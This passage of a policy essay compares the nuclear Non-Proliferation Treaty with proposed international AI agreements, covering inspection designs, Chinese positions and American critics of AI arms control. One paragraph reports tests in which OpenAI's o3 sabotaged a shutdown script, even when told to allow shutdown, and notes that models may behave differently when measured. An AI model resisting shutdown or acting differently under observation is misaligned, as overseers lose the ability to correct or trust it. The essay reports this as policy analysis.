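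Latecomers have another reason to care who receives the inspectors' findings. Iran complained at the review conference that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and Shen called such unauthorised strikes a serious violation of international law. A government that declares its data centres to an agency may wonder whether the declaration will protect them or make them targets. MIRI's earlier draft treaty, which allowed strikes on the hardware of states that refused to join, would do little to reassure that government.

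### Three designs for an agency

An agency could inspect every developer above a certain size, in any country. American and Chinese companies would then receive most of the visits and bear most of the inconvenience and risk to their secrets. China's nearest nuclear precedent is its support for a "non-discriminatory" and effectively verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which would also bind the recognised nuclear-weapon states. Governments have never agreed on such a treaty, so China has not had to give anything up by supporting it. Equal inspection of AI would fit Beijing's principle of non-discrimination but be harder to reconcile with its principle that openness should be voluntary.

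An agency that inspected only latecomers, such as Malaysia and Brazil, would repeat the NPT's division with less justification. The treaty allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons, so checking whether those states were making any would have been pointless. With AI, the greatest danger probably comes from the next and largest training runs, which are most likely to happen in the United States or China, where the agency would not inspect.

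The best-known proposals for an agency would not work this way, but export controls can produce something similar. The leaked American draft that Yao and Li described, for example, could have required checks on large foreign buyers of chips but not on American companies building at home. Letting the leading countries volunteer a few data centres would hardly help, because a developer that wanted to avoid inspection could train its model at a site its government had not offered.

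A third kind of agency would set standards and help members meet them without inspecting anyone, much as WAICO plans to do. This could achieve something because some AI standards and testing practices are already public. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that AI began as a commercial technology, so negotiators can refer to these practices more easily than to classified weapons programmes. A member could publish its test results and invite others to repeat the tests. Such an agency would create no privileged class of states, but it could not reassure one government that another was not training a model in secret.

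The most promising combination may be a standards agency open to all, with compulsory inspection for any developer above a high size threshold. Most latecomers would fall below the threshold at first, and a Brazilian company that grew as large as an American one would face the same rules. But China and the United States would both have to accept more scrutiny than they do as nuclear powers.

### The American case against inspecting China

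Some American critics reject all AI arms control with China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants such agreements so that it can cheat on them. They write that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that slowing everyone down helps the side that is behind if that side secretly keeps going.

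Their argument about verification concerns the technology itself. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". The things that matter are chip-hours, weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could monitor none of these well enough to enforce a ceiling. They also cite the failures of present controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

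AI inspectors would face another difficulty that nuclear inspectors do not, because a model, unlike plutonium, might change its behaviour when someone measures it. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that any agreement would have to treat models as possible agents.

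The objection that nobody can inspect a model's purpose correctly rules out an agreement that lets models write legal briefs but forbids using them for phishing. It applies much less to a limit on the size of training runs, which depend on large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, cloud access and even chips already in use abroad, and think these could preserve the West's advantage for up to ten years. Enforcing those controls without China's cooperation would mean tracking much of the same hardware with fewer rights of access than a treaty inspector would have.

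They could reply that a treaty has to work more reliably than export controls, which can leak and still slow China down. One large secret training run could defeat a treaty under which the United States had stopped its own runs. This is their best argument, and an agreement would therefore need inspectors who could find hidden clusters before a run finished. But a treaty with a country that might cheat needs stronger inspection than one between friends, so the argument gives no reason to prefer promises to inspections.

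The evidence that China would cheat is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on trade agreements and on the records of the Soviet Union and of Germany after Versailles. American officials also accuse China of a prohibited nuclear test in 2020, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), but China says it has observed its testing moratorium. The claim that Beijing is eager for AI arms control looks weaker, because the organisation it founded has no evident power to inspect or limit anyone.

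Dodge and Hochberg fear that an agreement would let latecomers catch up, while Su and Jia fear that it would keep latecomers behind. Both fears could be justified, depending on the terms. A cap on new training would help China if China cheated, but a cap that left existing models in use would preserve America's lead. Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible, which is the policy Chinese writers have in mind when they complain of a technological monopoly.

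### What the treaty's members received

Many non-nuclear states still want more help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 2024 the Non-Aligned group, the largest group of treaty members, again called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, according to a United Nations meeting record. The treaty promises this exchange but sets no amount or deadline, so a supplier can refuse a sale and still claim to comply.

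China sides with the buyers in this dispute. Shen told the review conference on 5 May that countries had long restricted normal nuclear cooperation "under the pretext of non-proliferation". He objected to discriminatory treatment and to using export controls for geopolitical ends. He also listed what China provides, including 12 nuclear research facilities and experimental platforms that it has opened to foreign users.

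In its report to the same conference, the ministry extends this complaint beyond nuclear energy. It acknowledges that emerging technologies pose proliferation risks, but says that non-proliferation must not become a "decoupling" tool for abusing export controls or undermine developing countries' right to peaceful science and technology. The passage does not mention AI, but it is the closest that an official Chinese text on the NPT comes to the argument over AI chips. Here the ministry objects to how countries use non-proliferation, but not to the treaty's division of states into two classes.

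The review conference failed on 22 May, after its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft outcome document from 13 pages to eight to seek consensus. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Peaceful use was therefore not the main cause of the failure, although the dispute was partly about how much protection a non-nuclear state gets from accepting inspection.

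The two classes did clash over disarmament. The five recognised states, including China, worked together to remove from the draft specific commitments about their own weapons. The abandoned text would also have arranged for other members to question them in person about their national reports at the next conference, in 2031. VOI's *China Disappointed at the Deadlock in Nuclear Disarmament Talks at the UN* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman afterwards called for defending every country's legitimate interest in peaceful nuclear energy. China thus spoke for the non-nuclear states on access to technology while helping the other four recognised states keep their obligations vague.

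The conference did not take up AI's connection with nuclear weapons either, as Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) points out.

### What an AI agreement could offer

Negotiators could offer restricted countries computing power, access to models or relief from export controls. These benefits differ in value and in how easy they would be to take away.

Shared computing power would help universities and ministries more than it would help a country trying to reach the frontier. Suppose the leading countries gave a hundred H100s to each of a hundred latecomers. At 2025 prices, the 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million. Running at half speed, one country's hundred chips would take more than 300 years to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training. The country could still use them to adapt an open model to a local language in a reasonable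 time. But under MIRI's limits, even a cluster of that size would have to be in a monitored facility, so the recipients would also have to accept inspectors.

Access to a foreign model costs less to provide and is easier to withdraw. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. Anthropic was selling a newer Fable to the public by November, but a hospital that relied on the service would have seen that one government could quickly interrupt it. Published weights would be a more secure benefit than access to a service.

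Chinese scholars also worry about benefits that leave the recipient dependent. Yao and his colleagues argue that cooperation should go beyond selling equipment, opening platforms and giving short courses. They want developing countries to have their own computing infrastructure, trained people, models for less common languages and tools for testing safety. Otherwise, they write, these countries may long remain customers who supply data and follow other people's rules. One scheme they describe, under the G20 group of large economies, would set up five AI centres in Africa for uses such as farming and health care. This would be a useful start, though five centres are few for a continent with more than fifty countries.

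China would value relief from export controls most, because it needs advanced chips more than training places. It could hardly object in principle to conditions on sales, since as a nuclear supplier it requires buyers to use its exports peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards and get its consent before passing them on. The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales to China. China might find similar checks more acceptable if they came from an international agency, and even more so if American companies faced them too.

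All these offers face an objection that Dodge and Hochberg draw from Atoms for Peace, whose technology and trained specialists sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Chips are even easier to repurpose than reactors. More generous benefits would therefore increase the need for inspection, and countries under stricter inspection could fairly ask for more in return. An agreement could improve on the NPT by stating the benefits as precisely as the duties, for example in chip-hours per year, and by suspending a country's duties if suppliers failed to deliver.

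Some features that would reassure latecomers conflict with each other. Consensus gives the weakest member a real say, but the last three NPT review conferences have failed to reach it, and an agency that needed unanimity might never lower a threshold fast enough to keep up with better training methods. China has said a good deal about exclusion, export controls and the UN, but very little about inspecting AI or revising limits on it.

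| Feature | Provokes the treaty comparison | Eases it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat of authority | One government or the two leading powers run the agency | The UN or a body open to every state runs it | **Chinese statement:** China's 2023 Initiative supports talks at the UN, and Yao rejects a closed system defined by a few countries |
| Voting | Only the leading states have vetoes | Members have equal votes or decide by consensus | **Observed behaviour:** China accepted one vote per member in WAICO, though WAICO has little power over its members |
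| Equal duties | Inspectors visit only latecomers | The same threshold triggers inspection everywhere | **Reasoned inference:** China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for non-discriminatory verification of disarmament, but China also benefits from unequal nuclear inspection |
| Revisable limits | A past date fixes each country's class, or only the leaders can change the limits | All members vote at scheduled reviews | **Reasoned inference** from the 1967 cutoff and the treaty's indefinite extension |
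| Benefits | The agreement promises help without amounts or dates | It sets amounts and deadlines, and duties lapse if suppliers fail to deliver | **Reasoned inference:** Shen complains of restricted nuclear cooperation but does not propose this remedy |
| Export relief | Countries that comply still cannot buy chips | Passing inspection brings a right to buy | **Chinese statement** for the complaint, since the ministry opposes non-proliferation as a "decoupling" tool; **reasoned inference** for the remedy |
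| Target of restrictions | The rules limit which countries may build advanced AI | The rules forbid specified misuse by anyone | **Chinese statement:** Liao and Zheng support controls aimed at terrorists and criminals |
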